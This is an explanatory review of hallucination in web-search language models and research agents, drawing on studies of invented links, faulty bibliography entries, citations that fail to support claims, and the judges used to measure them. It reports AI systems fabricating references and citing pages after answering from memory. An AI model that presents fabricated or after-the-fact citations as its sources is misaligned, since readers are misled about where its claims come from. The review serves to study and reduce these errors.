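# Hallucination in language models with web search: how often it happens, why instructions do not remove it, and what reduces it

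## How a model with web search answers, and where errors can enter

A language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, following statistical patterns learned from a large body of text. Its training ends on some date, and it retains only part of what the training covered, so companies now connect their models to search engines. A search-augmented model can query a search engine and read the results before it answers. A deep research agent is a search-augmented model that runs many searches in sequence and writes a long report with citations. Both still produce hallucinations, which are statements or references presented as fact that neither the cited source nor any other evidence supports.

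Search does remove a great many errors. Without it a model has only its memory from training, meaning whatever it can reproduce from the training data without looking anything up, and that memory holds nothing about last month and not much about obscure subjects. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive, and asked models whether a given statement of the fact was accurate. Nearly every statement came in a current and an outdated version, so a coin toss would score about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 55.7% closed-book, which means answering from training alone, with no search and no documents supplied. With live web search it scored 97.5%. (Both figures leave out replies that gave no verdict.)

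SimpleQA, a test from 2024, asks short factual questions that each have a single undisputed answer. By 2025, GPT-5-thinking with web search got 95.1% of them right, according to Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*. Roughly 3% of SimpleQA's questions are probably faulty, so that is about as high as a score can go. Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test, with long conversations about law, medicine, research and code, and other groups have also built harder tests. The errors found in such tests can enter at any of several steps between the question and the finished answer.

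### From question to answer

Take an invented question about an invented museum: who runs the Ellery Maritime Museum, and how many people visited it last year?

The model may not search at all. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude, the model searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly from stable knowledge, such as mathematics or established facts. OpenAI's current search tool also leaves the choice to the model. A model that treated the museum's directorship as stable knowledge would name whoever held the post in its training data.

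If the model does search, it writes the query itself, usually in a few words. In an example that Google gives developers, a question about who won Euro 2024 becomes "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The museum question can first go wrong at this step. If the query is "Ellery Museum director", without the word "Maritime", the search engine may return pages about an art museum of the same name in another country, and every later step will then rely on pages about the wrong museum. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of deep research agents by the stage at which they arise, and classes bad queries as planning failures. In one of its examples, an agent searching for jobs silently drops the requirement that the job be full-time.

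The search engine returns a list of results, typically with a title, an address and a snippet (a few lines of text) for each page. To read more, the model has to open the page, which is a separate action. OpenAI lists three actions for its reasoning models: searching, opening a page and finding a passage within a page. The model can answer without opening any page. In the tests by Walters and colleagues, Luna searched every time, and each search returned 23 results on average, yet it opened no page in 53.6% of cases. When the researchers gave several models an identical list of ten results, the share of questions answered without opening a page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0% across models.

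For the museum, the top snippet might come from a three-year-old newspaper article that names the former director, while the museum's own staff page, third on the list, names her successor. The model answers from the snippet. Walters and colleagues recorded a similar real case. They told Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over the job on 1 March, but Luna confirmed the claim. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and cited an old article on PayPal's own site.

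Snippets are more reliable for some subjects than others. For company finances, they contained the current value for 45 of 50 facts. For changes to drug labels, they did so for only 5 of 62, because the relevant clause sits deep in a long document. Across all the models that worked from the fixed list, answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. This doesn't prove that skipping the page causes the error, since the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. A smaller experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers showed Google's gemma-4-31b 50 claims that named an athlete's former club. Given a list of search results, the model accepted 14 of the claims, all without opening a page. It accepted none when the researchers pasted the athlete's current Wikipedia page into the prompt.

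A page can also be wrong. Suppose the model opens the newspaper article for the visitor count, and the article gives 410,000 where the museum had reported 140,000. The model copies the figure and cites the article correctly, but the reader still gets a false number.

The software then adds the snippets and any opened pages to the model's context, the text it processes to write its answer, which also includes the question and any instructions. The context has a size limit, and OpenAI caps the part available to web search at 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), even for models that could take more. Developers can further restrict how much of each result is included. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes and runs code that filters the results before they reach the context. These limits and filters save money and keep out irrelevant text, but a filter could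 also remove evidence the model needs.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the context and its training, and the software selects one. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in their research survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, count this probabilistic selection among the influences on hallucination at the time of answering. When a model has web search, the retrieved pages and what it learned in training feed into the same calculation, and the output doesn't show which one supplied a given word. For example, a sentence introducing the museum leads naturally to a founding date, so the model writes "opened in 1974" even though none of the pages gave a date, and the phrase looks just like the well-sourced phrases around it.

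A model may answer wrongly even when it has a page that contains the correct answer. In the experiment with former clubs, qwen3-8b, a much smaller model, accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims even though it was given the correct page. Walters and colleagues also examined the network's layers as it answered questions about transfers, with a prompt that contained both an outdated fact sheet and the current page. Where qwen3-8b failed, the page affected the computation, but too weakly to change the answer. The new club at first ranked ahead of the old one in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers.

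A deep research agent repeats this loop dozens of times, so an early mistake can carry into later rounds. If the agent settles on the wrong museum in an early round, it will go on to run sensible queries about that museum's budget, trustees and building plans. Zhan and colleagues call this propagation. They also describe agents that retrieve the decisive document but ignore it and rely on less relevant ones.

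### Where the link comes from

The last step is to attach citations. Systems do this in different ways, which affects the errors a link can have.

In some systems the model writes the link itself, as part of the text. xAI's *Citations*, part of the documentation for the Grok models, describes links that the model inserts where it refers to sources, and that appear on the screen as it generates the answer. The model generates these web addresses as tokens, just like the rest of the text. If the museum's site keeps its annual reports at addresses that end in the year, a model can produce an address that fits that pattern for last year's report, even though the museum never published a report there.

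In other systems, software adds the links after the model has written the answer. Google has offered developers a version that returns the finished answer with a record matching each stretch of text to entries in the list of retrieved pages. A short program then inserts the links, working from the end of the answer so that the positions of earlier text don't change. OpenAI describes an intermediate approach, in which the model writes a short identifier for the source and the developer's software looks it up and turns it into a link.

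A link that software copies from the list of retrieved pages leads to a page that the search engine found at some point. Restricting citations to such pages is itself a safeguard, but the page may still not support the sentence that cites it. A model with search may also write links that do not come from its search results. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined links from commercial systems with search and found patterns that suggest some models do this, though the researchers could not see inside the systems to confirm it.

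Citations also don't reliably show how a model produced its answer. A model often consults more pages than it cites, and OpenAI makes the two lists available separately. A model can also answer from memory and then cite a page that happens to fit. Researchers who tested one open model with deliberately altered documents found this in up to 57% of citations, a result that both Rao and colleagues and Walters and colleagues cite. The test conditions were artificial, so the share in ordinary use could be quite different.

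### Telling the failures apart

The address of the museum's non-existent report is a fabricated reference, meaning a link, paper or case that does not exist. The founding date of 1974 becomes an unsupported claim if the model cites the staff page for it, because that page exists but does not contain the date. Fan and colleagues first check whether the reference is real, then whether it contains the content, and they count a claim as hallucinated if it fails either check.

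An unsupported claim can be true. The museum may well have opened in 1974, and another page in the search results may give the date. Zhan and colleagues therefore distinguish misattribution, where the cited page does not support the claim but another retrieved page may, from fabrication, where nothing the agent retrieved supports it. A misattributed claim with good evidence elsewhere is a citation error. It will mislead anyone who follows the link, but it is not a hallucination in the strict sense.

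Dead links are harder to classify, because real pages disappear too. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study which found that a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible, a problem known as link rot. To separate link rot from invention, they first test whether a link resolves, meaning that the server returns a page and not an error. If it does not, they look it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They class a link as stale if the archive has a copy, since the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it has none. This method would wrongly count a real page as an invention if the archive never saved it.

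The inflated visitor count differs from the earlier errors because the model repeated its source accurately, but the source was false. Comparing the answer with the cited article would not reveal the error.

The remaining two errors, the wrong museum and the former director, are retrieval errors. The right evidence never reached the model, or was on a page it did not open. Fan and colleagues distinguish hallucination from retrieval errors, outdated training data and faulty reasoning, arguing that each reflects a different ability and deserves its own test. Lamba and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any output that is factually incorrect, self-contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. Their definition would include the PayPal answer and the visitor count. The narrower definition is useful in practice because it separates errors that need different fixes. For example,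 a better search query would correct the wrong museum but not the founding date.

Abstention means declining to answer or stating that the evidence is insufficient, and for many questions it is the right response. Over-abstention means declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. For example, the staff page names the director, but the model says it could not establish who she is.

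### Prompts and instructions

A model receives instructions through the system prompt and the user prompt. The product's developer writes the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and is normally hidden from users. The user types the user prompt. A prompt-level instruction is a sentence in either prompt about how the model should behave, such as "do not invent sources".

Such instructions are common in products and research. OpenAI gives developers sample wording that includes "Never invent source IDs" and, for answers that should rest only on supplied documents, "Never cite outside knowledge". In one experiment, Rao and colleagues used a system prompt that told the models to cite academic or scholarly sources. Fan and colleagues added a request for inline citations to every user question, including follow-ups.

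An instruction of this kind enters the context as text, alongside the question and the retrieved pages, and changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Developers can also use structural safeguards, which are measures built into the system or its training that do not depend on the model obeying a sentence in the prompt. Anthropic's guide illustrates both approaches. A developer can ask Claude in the system prompt to search less often, and Claude will tend to comply, but a developer who needs a firm limit sets a maximum in the software, and any search beyond it returns an error. OpenAI's guide combines the two for citations by giving developers the sentence about not inventing identifiers and also telling them to validate the result before any user sees it.

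## Invented links and wrong references

In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search products on articles from 20 news publishers. More than half of the responses from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok 3 contained invented or broken links, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*. That count includes both addresses that never existed and real pages that had gone offline. Two University of Pennsylvania studies from April 2026, one of links and one of bibliography entries, examined references one at a time with search switched on.

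### How the link test works

To study links, Rao and colleagues first used DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Its makers had already collected reports from 23 systems in 2025. Rao and colleagues analysed ten of these systems: two deep research agents and eight ordinary search-augmented models. They excluded three others whose links were all classified as invented, because those systems had apparently not searched the web. The paper reports 53,090 links in this collection, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger figure probably includes systems outside the analysis.

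A script extracted every web address from the reports and requested each page's header, to check whether the page existed without downloading it. If a server refused that kind of request, the script requested the full page. A link counted as failed if the request returned an error code, the connection failed or no reply came within the time limit. The researchers did not count the "forbidden" code as a failure, since academic publishers often send it to automated visitors while showing the page to people. The script then looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine to separate stale links, whose pages once existed, from invented ones.

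| System | Links | Did not load | Stale | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
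| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Google's deep research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Across the ten systems, 5% to 18% of the links did not load, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed. Google's agent averaged 113 links per report, of which about 15 would be invented at its rate. OpenAI's agent averaged 41, of which one or two would be invented. None of the ten systems is newer than 2025.

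### Why the figures are not lower bounds

Gaps in the archive can only inflate the measured rate of invented links, because a page that existed but was never saved looks like an invention. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and an appendix. They still call their rates lower bounds, partly because they say the archive is incomplete and some invented links could therefore pass as stale.

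The Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, estimates that it has preserved only about 15% of the pages that have otherwise vanished from the web. Some publishers also block its crawler; in April, Fortune (2026) cited a Wired count of 241 sites that do so, including the New York Times and USA Today.

The pages that AI systems cite are probably better known than the average vanished page, and the archive holds a larger share of them. It had copies of 61% to 65% of the failed links from the two Claude models and OpenAI's agent. Suppose it holds 65% of all the real pages that these systems cited and that later died. Stale links made up 6.6% of the links from OpenAI's agent, so about 10.2% would have pointed to real but dead pages (6.6 divided by 0.65). That matches the agent's total share of failed links, so it might have invented none. By the same arithmetic, the Claude models would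 have invented about 0.5% of their links. Google's agent would still have invented about 10.5%, because it had far more failed links than its stale ones can explain.

The four other OpenAI models have no stale links. About 110 of their links failed, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If these had been ordinary dead pages, it should have had copies of dozens. This result led the researchers to suspect that some models write links that do not come from their search results. However, the samples are small, and a formatting quirk in these models' links, such as extra text at the end, could also make every lookup fail.

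The published rates are estimates, and other weaknesses of the test could make them too high or too low. The test counts failed connections as dead links, but when the researchers opened 65 such links from a second collection in a real browser, about half led to working sites. Some pages may also have gone offline between the writing of the reports in 2025 and the test. Some sites, however, return a normal page for any address, so the test counts invented links to them as live. The exception for "forbidden" pages hardly matters, since 99.7% of the ones the researchers rechecked belonged to working sites.

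Ordinary search results also contain dead links. *How Often Do AI Assistants Hallucinate Links?* (Law, 2025) reports a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs of 16 million addresses cited by six AI assistants. It found that 2.38% of ChatGPT's links returned a "not found" error, compared with 0.84% for Google Search. These figures count only "not found" errors, but they suggest that about a third of ChatGPT's rate is what one would expect from any search engine.

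### Agents, subjects and the number of links

In the DRBench test, the two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, and the eight ordinary models 4.8%. Nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's product, so the 10.7% mostly reflects that one system. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. It is fairer to compare two products built on the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its links with ordinary search and 13.3% as a deep research agent. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent working through many pages may blend the patterns in their web addresses into new, plausible addresses, and that OpenAI may restrict its agent to links it has visited. They could not check either idea from outside the systems.

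Subjects were compared using a second collection, ExpertQA, whose 2,177 questions come from experts in 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 produced 168,021 links in response. The share of links that did not load ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In healthcare and medicine, it was 17.4% for Claude, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini.

These are rates of dead links, and the paper doesn't give a rate of invented links for this collection. For GPT-5.1, the researchers took the links from the record of the search call, which, according to the developer notes *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, lists every address consulted, not just those cited. For Claude, they used the blocks of search results. The differences between fields therefore mostly reflect how many dead pages the search tools return in each subject. Rao and colleagues point out that medical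 sites often move or remove pages as guidelines change.

Longer lists of links were no more reliable. GPT-5.1 produced 46 links per question, and 8.5% of them did not load. Claude produced 28, and 9.4% did not load. Gemini produced only 11 and had the lowest failure rate, 4.2%. The three models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether producing more links makes them less reliable.

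*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found that, in cardiology searches, ChatGPT-5 invented no references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, it invented ten references, or 17%, all beyond the eleventh place. Nine of the ten concerned one emerging topic, which also had the longest list, so either the list's length or the topic's novelty could be responsible. This pattern would occur if the model ran out of good results before filling the list.

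### Links from newer models

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested a later generation of models. It compared 14 models on 130 questions, some from DRBench, using the same deep research setup for each. All but one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links worked, as did 97.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 94.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, the lowest rate among the leading commercial models. Two open-weight models did worse, with 80.8% of links working for Llama 4 Maverick and 83.9% for a model listed as OSS-120B.

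In the older systems that Rao and colleagues tested, 81.5% to 94.6% of links loaded. Onweller and colleagues used a stricter test, which counts a paywall or a blocked visit as a failure, but they probably checked the links sooner after the models wrote them, so the two results are not quite comparable. They did not look up the failed links in an archive, so some of the 0% to 6% that failed must be real pages.

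They also varied how much searching two of the models could do, from 2 to 150 tool calls. The share of working links stayed above 92% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and showed no downward trend. It should have fallen if errors in links built up from one round to the next, as Rao and colleagues thought possible.

### Errors in bibliography entries

A link can work while the reference beside it names the wrong authors or year. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured such errors in BibTeX entries, the structured records scientists use to generate reference lists. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search, for the entries of 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each request gave the paper's title and first author. They checked nine fields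 in each entry, including the year, journal, page numbers and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), against bibliographic databases, and accepted details that matched any published version or preprint.

The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. About eight fields apply to each entry, and an error in any of them makes the entry wrong. If errors fell at random, only about 23% of entries would have none. The actual share is twice that because errors cluster in certain entries.

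Most of the errors were omissions, which are not hallucinations. The models left out 10.1% of the fields, got another 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8%, and took 1.0% from a different paper. Small differences in a title's wording or formatting counted as errors, but the author field only had to match the first author's surname, which the request had already supplied. Requiring every author's surname lowered accuracy in that field from 90.7% to 79.6%.

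Rao and Callison-Burch describe two patterns of error. In one, the model replaces the whole entry with the entry for another paper. They asked for a 2016 paper by Yamashita and colleagues about relapse after surgery for urinary tract cancer. GPT-5 returned the title, journal, volume, page numbers and DOI of another 2016 paper by the same first author on the same disease. The details all match each other, so only a reader who compares the title with the request will notice the mistake.

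In the other pattern, the model finds the right paper but gets one detail wrong. Gemini 3 Flash identified a 2012 paper by McAuley and Leskovec on social networks, but gave its pages as 539–547 where the database had 548–556. Both ranges cover nine pages. The researchers think the model remembered the paper's length but not its position in the volume, though it could also have copied the numbers from a source that numbers the volume's pages differently.

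Looking at which errors occur together helps to tell the patterns apart. The title was also wrong in 71% of entries with a wrong author, but the author was wrong in only 33% of entries with a wrong title. A wrong author tends to mean that much of the entry is wrong, whereas a wrong title is often just a slip in wording. Complete swaps are rare. Of the 1,372 faulty entries, only 14 had three or more fields from another paper, while 895 had errors in just one or two fields. The other 463 had at least three errors of mixed kinds.

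### Memory or search

Rao and Callison-Burch chose papers from three groups to find out whether the models relied on search or on memory from training. The famous papers are the most cited from 2010 to 2022, and their details probably appeared many times in the training data. The little-cited papers come from the bottom quarter of their journal or conference, so the models are less likely to have memorised them. The recent papers date from 2025 and 2026, mostly after the models' training ended, so for most of them the web is the only source of details. If search supplied the details every time, accuracy should be about the same in all three groups.

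| Share of fields correct | Famous | Little-cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| All three | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

Accuracy falls by 27.7 percentage points from famous papers to recent ones. Page numbers fall the most, from 93.2% correct to 41.4%. Each model ran a search for more than 97% of the recent papers, so the drop is not simply due to skipped searches. GPT-5 wrote 49 entries without searching, nearly all for famous papers, and still got 85.1% of the fields right, so a model can evidently produce most of a well-known reference from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they search, and that they often find the right paper and then write its details from memory.

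The gradient fits that account but does not prove it, because fame also affects what a search can find. Hundreds of web pages may list the details of a famous paper, while a search engine may not yet have indexed the only page about a new one. One of the researchers' checks suggests that search plays a part. Among recent papers on artificial intelligence, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% for papers from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Memory can't explain this drop, because OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as October 2024, before any of these papers appeared.

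Gemini's much smaller decline also suggests that better search can make up for most of what is missing from a model's memory. Rerunning all 931 requests without search would show how much memory contributes in each group.

### References from the latest models

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the product in its default form with questions based on guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons. Of the 2,736 references ChatGPT-5 gave, 195 (7.1%) were invented, and fewer than half were correct in every detail. The default product decides when to search, so some of these references may have come from memory alone.

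The most recent test with search, by Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, covers a model from July 2026. They first asked three systems from mid-2025 for literature on eight research projects and checked the 641 references that the human experts had not also chosen. Of these, 3% were fabricated and 64% were real papers with at least one wrong detail. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 21 of the 22 fabrications. Of the references from ChatGPT's deep research agent, 78% were correct in every detail and none were fabricated. This is more evidence that agents do not necessarily invent more than simpler systems.

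The researchers then repeated one of the eight projects with ChatGPT Pro 5.5. All 40 of the references they checked were real and correct in every detail. This is only weak evidence that the new model invents fewer references, because the old rate of 3% would produce about one invented reference in 40, and a true rate as high as 7% could still produce none by chance. The improvement in details is much less likely to be due to chance. Even at the error rate of the 2025 deep research agent, which got 22% of its references wrong, about nine of the 40 would have contained an error.

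Hell and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better tool use and more computation per answer, and less to knowledge stored in the model. Results from models without search are consistent with this. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026), five models first released in 2026 were tested without search, and 35.3% of their responses were invented references.

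## Claims that the cited page does not support

A reference can be correct in every detail and still not support the claim it is cited for. Readers are less likely to notice this than a dead link, because they have to open the source and look for the relevant passage. It is also much more common. On the research questions in Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test, two leading models with web search gave a wrong or non-existent reference for 6% to 7% of their claims. Another 23% of one model's claims and 46% of the other's had a correct reference that did not support them.

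In one of the researchers' examples, an answer describes SimpleQA, the older test of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". It cites the right paper, with the right authors and year, but the paper states that the answers to SimpleQA's questions "should not change over time".

Medical answers had already shown the same problem. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a program that splits a model's answer into single statements and has a second model compare each one with the cited sources. In an early version of the study, the second model, GPT-4, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That was more often than the doctors agreed with one another, according to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*.

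Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, nearly half of responses contained such a statement, and about 30% of individual statements were not fully supported. Rates per response are usually higher than rates per statement because a response is counted if even one of its statements lacks full support. GPT-4o is now an old model, and HalluHard tested later models on harder questions.

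### What HalluHard asks

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from an existing collection. One asks whether a court should admit testimony that a mechanic accused of assault said the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. It wrote the medical questions from published treatment guidelines. The papers and guidelines are old enough that the models could have been trained on them. The coding questions cover four programming languages, and one asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular job.

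After the model answers, a second model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources inline. The legal version requires a citation at the end of each sentence that relies on a source.

Instructing a model to cite a source for every claim makes the claims checkable, but it may also raise the error rate. To meet the requirement, the model may attach a source to a sentence it wrote from memory.

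To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and checked five randomly chosen claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model in each subject. For coding, they used all 200 questions, which gave 600 answers.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

The judge is a program that runs several steps. First, a language model extracts claims from the answer. It skips claims without a citation, so the results give the share of cited claims that fail.

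The judge then looks for evidence. A model writes a search query, receives five candidate sources and decides whether they are enough to settle the claim. If not, it refines the query and searches again, up to five times. In each round, the judge can read the full text of the most promising sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.

HalluHard's judge improves on SAFE, an older and widely used checker, mainly by reading the full text of sources. SAFE uses only the snippets in the search results. In one case, an answer cited a review article on leptoquarks (hypothetical particles) for a claim about their effect on a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the review only in general terms. HalluHard's judge opened the article and found the supporting passage.

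A full paper is too long to compare with every claim, so software cuts the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5-mini then checks the reference and the content separately. The reference passes only if it exists and all its details are correct, and the content passes only if the source fully supports it. If the result is inconclusive, the claim goes to a model that runs its own web searches.

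The judge does not count a claim as hallucinated if a technical problem, such as a blocked page, prevents the check, or if the response marks the claim as uncertain.

Coding answers rarely cite sources, so they get a different test. GPT-5-mini checks the whole answer with web search and fails the answer if it finds even one invented package (a bundle of ready-made code), installation command or function. The coding figures are shares of answers, while the others are shares of claims.

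### How far to trust the judge

Two postgraduate students checked about 120 claims in ten answers to research questions by hand, which took about ten hours. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts. The judge matched their agreed verdicts 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. A third person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions in law and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content.

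Most of the disagreements on content were about how strict to be. One answer cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on letting students struggle, and added sample questions that a physics teacher might ask. The judge failed the claim because the book does not contain those questions, but the student reviewers accepted it. The judge was too lenient on a claim about a trademark case, accepting a general rule about puns in brand names that the human reviewer considered an extrapolation from the court's ruling.

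The judge also fails references for trivial errors, so some of the "wrong" references are real papers. It failed one because the answer gave the article's last page as 644, while the publisher lists it as 645.

Fan and colleagues don't report how often the judge was too strict and how often it was too lenient, so the published rates could be several percentage points too high or too low. Small gaps between models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the effect of search is usually much larger than this possible error.

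### What changed with search

The researchers tested two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, both with and without web search. They left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned.

| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, closed-book | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
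| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, closed-book | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

On average, search halved the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Both models came out in late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The average rate without search fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 Thinking in August 2025 to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking that December.

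For the research questions, the paper also reports reference failures and content failures separately. With search, references failed for 7.0% of Claude's claims and 6.4% of GPT's, while content failed for 29.5% and 51.6%, respectively. The content figures include most or all of the claims with a wrong reference, because the judge automatically fails the content when the reference fails. The rate of unsupported claims is the total hallucination rate minus the reference failure rate.

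| Research questions | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | No failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, closed-book | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, closed-book | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both models. Among claims with a correct reference, it also reduced the share that the cited page did not support, from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 74% to 24% for Claude. The unsupported share of all GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims barely fell, from 47.2% to 46.2%, because only claims with a correct reference are counted as unsupported, and far more claims had one after search.

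Search did not help everywhere. With it, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rate in coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. With samples of this size, both increases could easily be due to chance. Even without search, GPT-5.2's rate in law varied with reasoning effort, from 28.8% at low effort to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

Even so, it is surprising that search did not lower Claude's hallucination rate on coding questions, since the documentation for most packages is online and GPT's rate fell by half. Claude may have searched less often for coding questions, but the paper does not explain the result.

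### Why a correct reference comes with the wrong content

A paper's title appears across the web in reference lists, databases and news articles, but its detailed findings often appear only in the paper itself. Fan and colleagues suggest that models therefore learn titles better than contents, which would explain why models get references right more often than claims about them, even when they can't look anything up.

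A side experiment with short questions supports the idea that models are most likely to hallucinate about subjects they half know. The researchers asked about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about ones they had made up. Models were more likely to decline to answer about the made-up items and more likely to answer wrongly about the real ones, possibly because the training data contains a little information about a real but obscure paper, enough for a model to guess the rest, but none about an invented one.

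Search can fill such gaps only if the model can read what it finds. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the tested models could not open PDFs directly from the links in their search results, although the judge could. A model might therefore find the right paper, see only its title and abstract, and supply the details of the method or results from memory.

This may also explain much of the gap between the two models. GPT retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, which are usually ordinary web pages. If so, Claude's lower rate comes partly from choosing sources that were easier to read, rather than from reading more carefully. Giving both models the full text of the same papers would separate the two explanations.

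Claude's choice also has a drawback, because an encyclopedia article may fully support a sentence and still be a poor authority for a specialist question. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 paper on health misinformation, treats adequacy as a separate test. After asking whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim, one should ask whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. HalluHard checks only existence and support.

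### Mistakes that return later in the conversation

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates tended to rise from the first answer to the third. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier mistakes. A model bases each new answer on the whole conversation so far, including any wrong references in its earlier answers.

Some of the wrong references in the first answers to research questions turned up again later. GPT-5.2 without its thinking mode repeated 34 of 166 (20%), GPT-5.2 Thinking repeated 19 of 152 (13%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). The models in this count worked without search, so the figures don't show how often a model with search repeats its errors.

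Models do repeat their earlier errors, but this is weak evidence that the repetition causes the rise in hallucination. A model that has stored the wrong details of a paper could write them again even if it never saw its first answer. The model that writes the follow-up questions is also told to make them specific and build on what came before, and specific questions may be harder to answer correctly.

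In the coding conversations, the error rate fell over the three turns, apparently because the questions narrowed from a broad request to build something to fixing a single function. A cleaner experiment would separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of the questions by correcting the first two answers before asking the third question, and comparing the results with uncorrected conversations.

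### Google's AI Overviews

HalluHard is difficult by design, whereas *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examines a product that more than two billion people use, the summaries Google shows above its search results. Google has written that these summaries "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because they draw on pages its search engine has retrieved.

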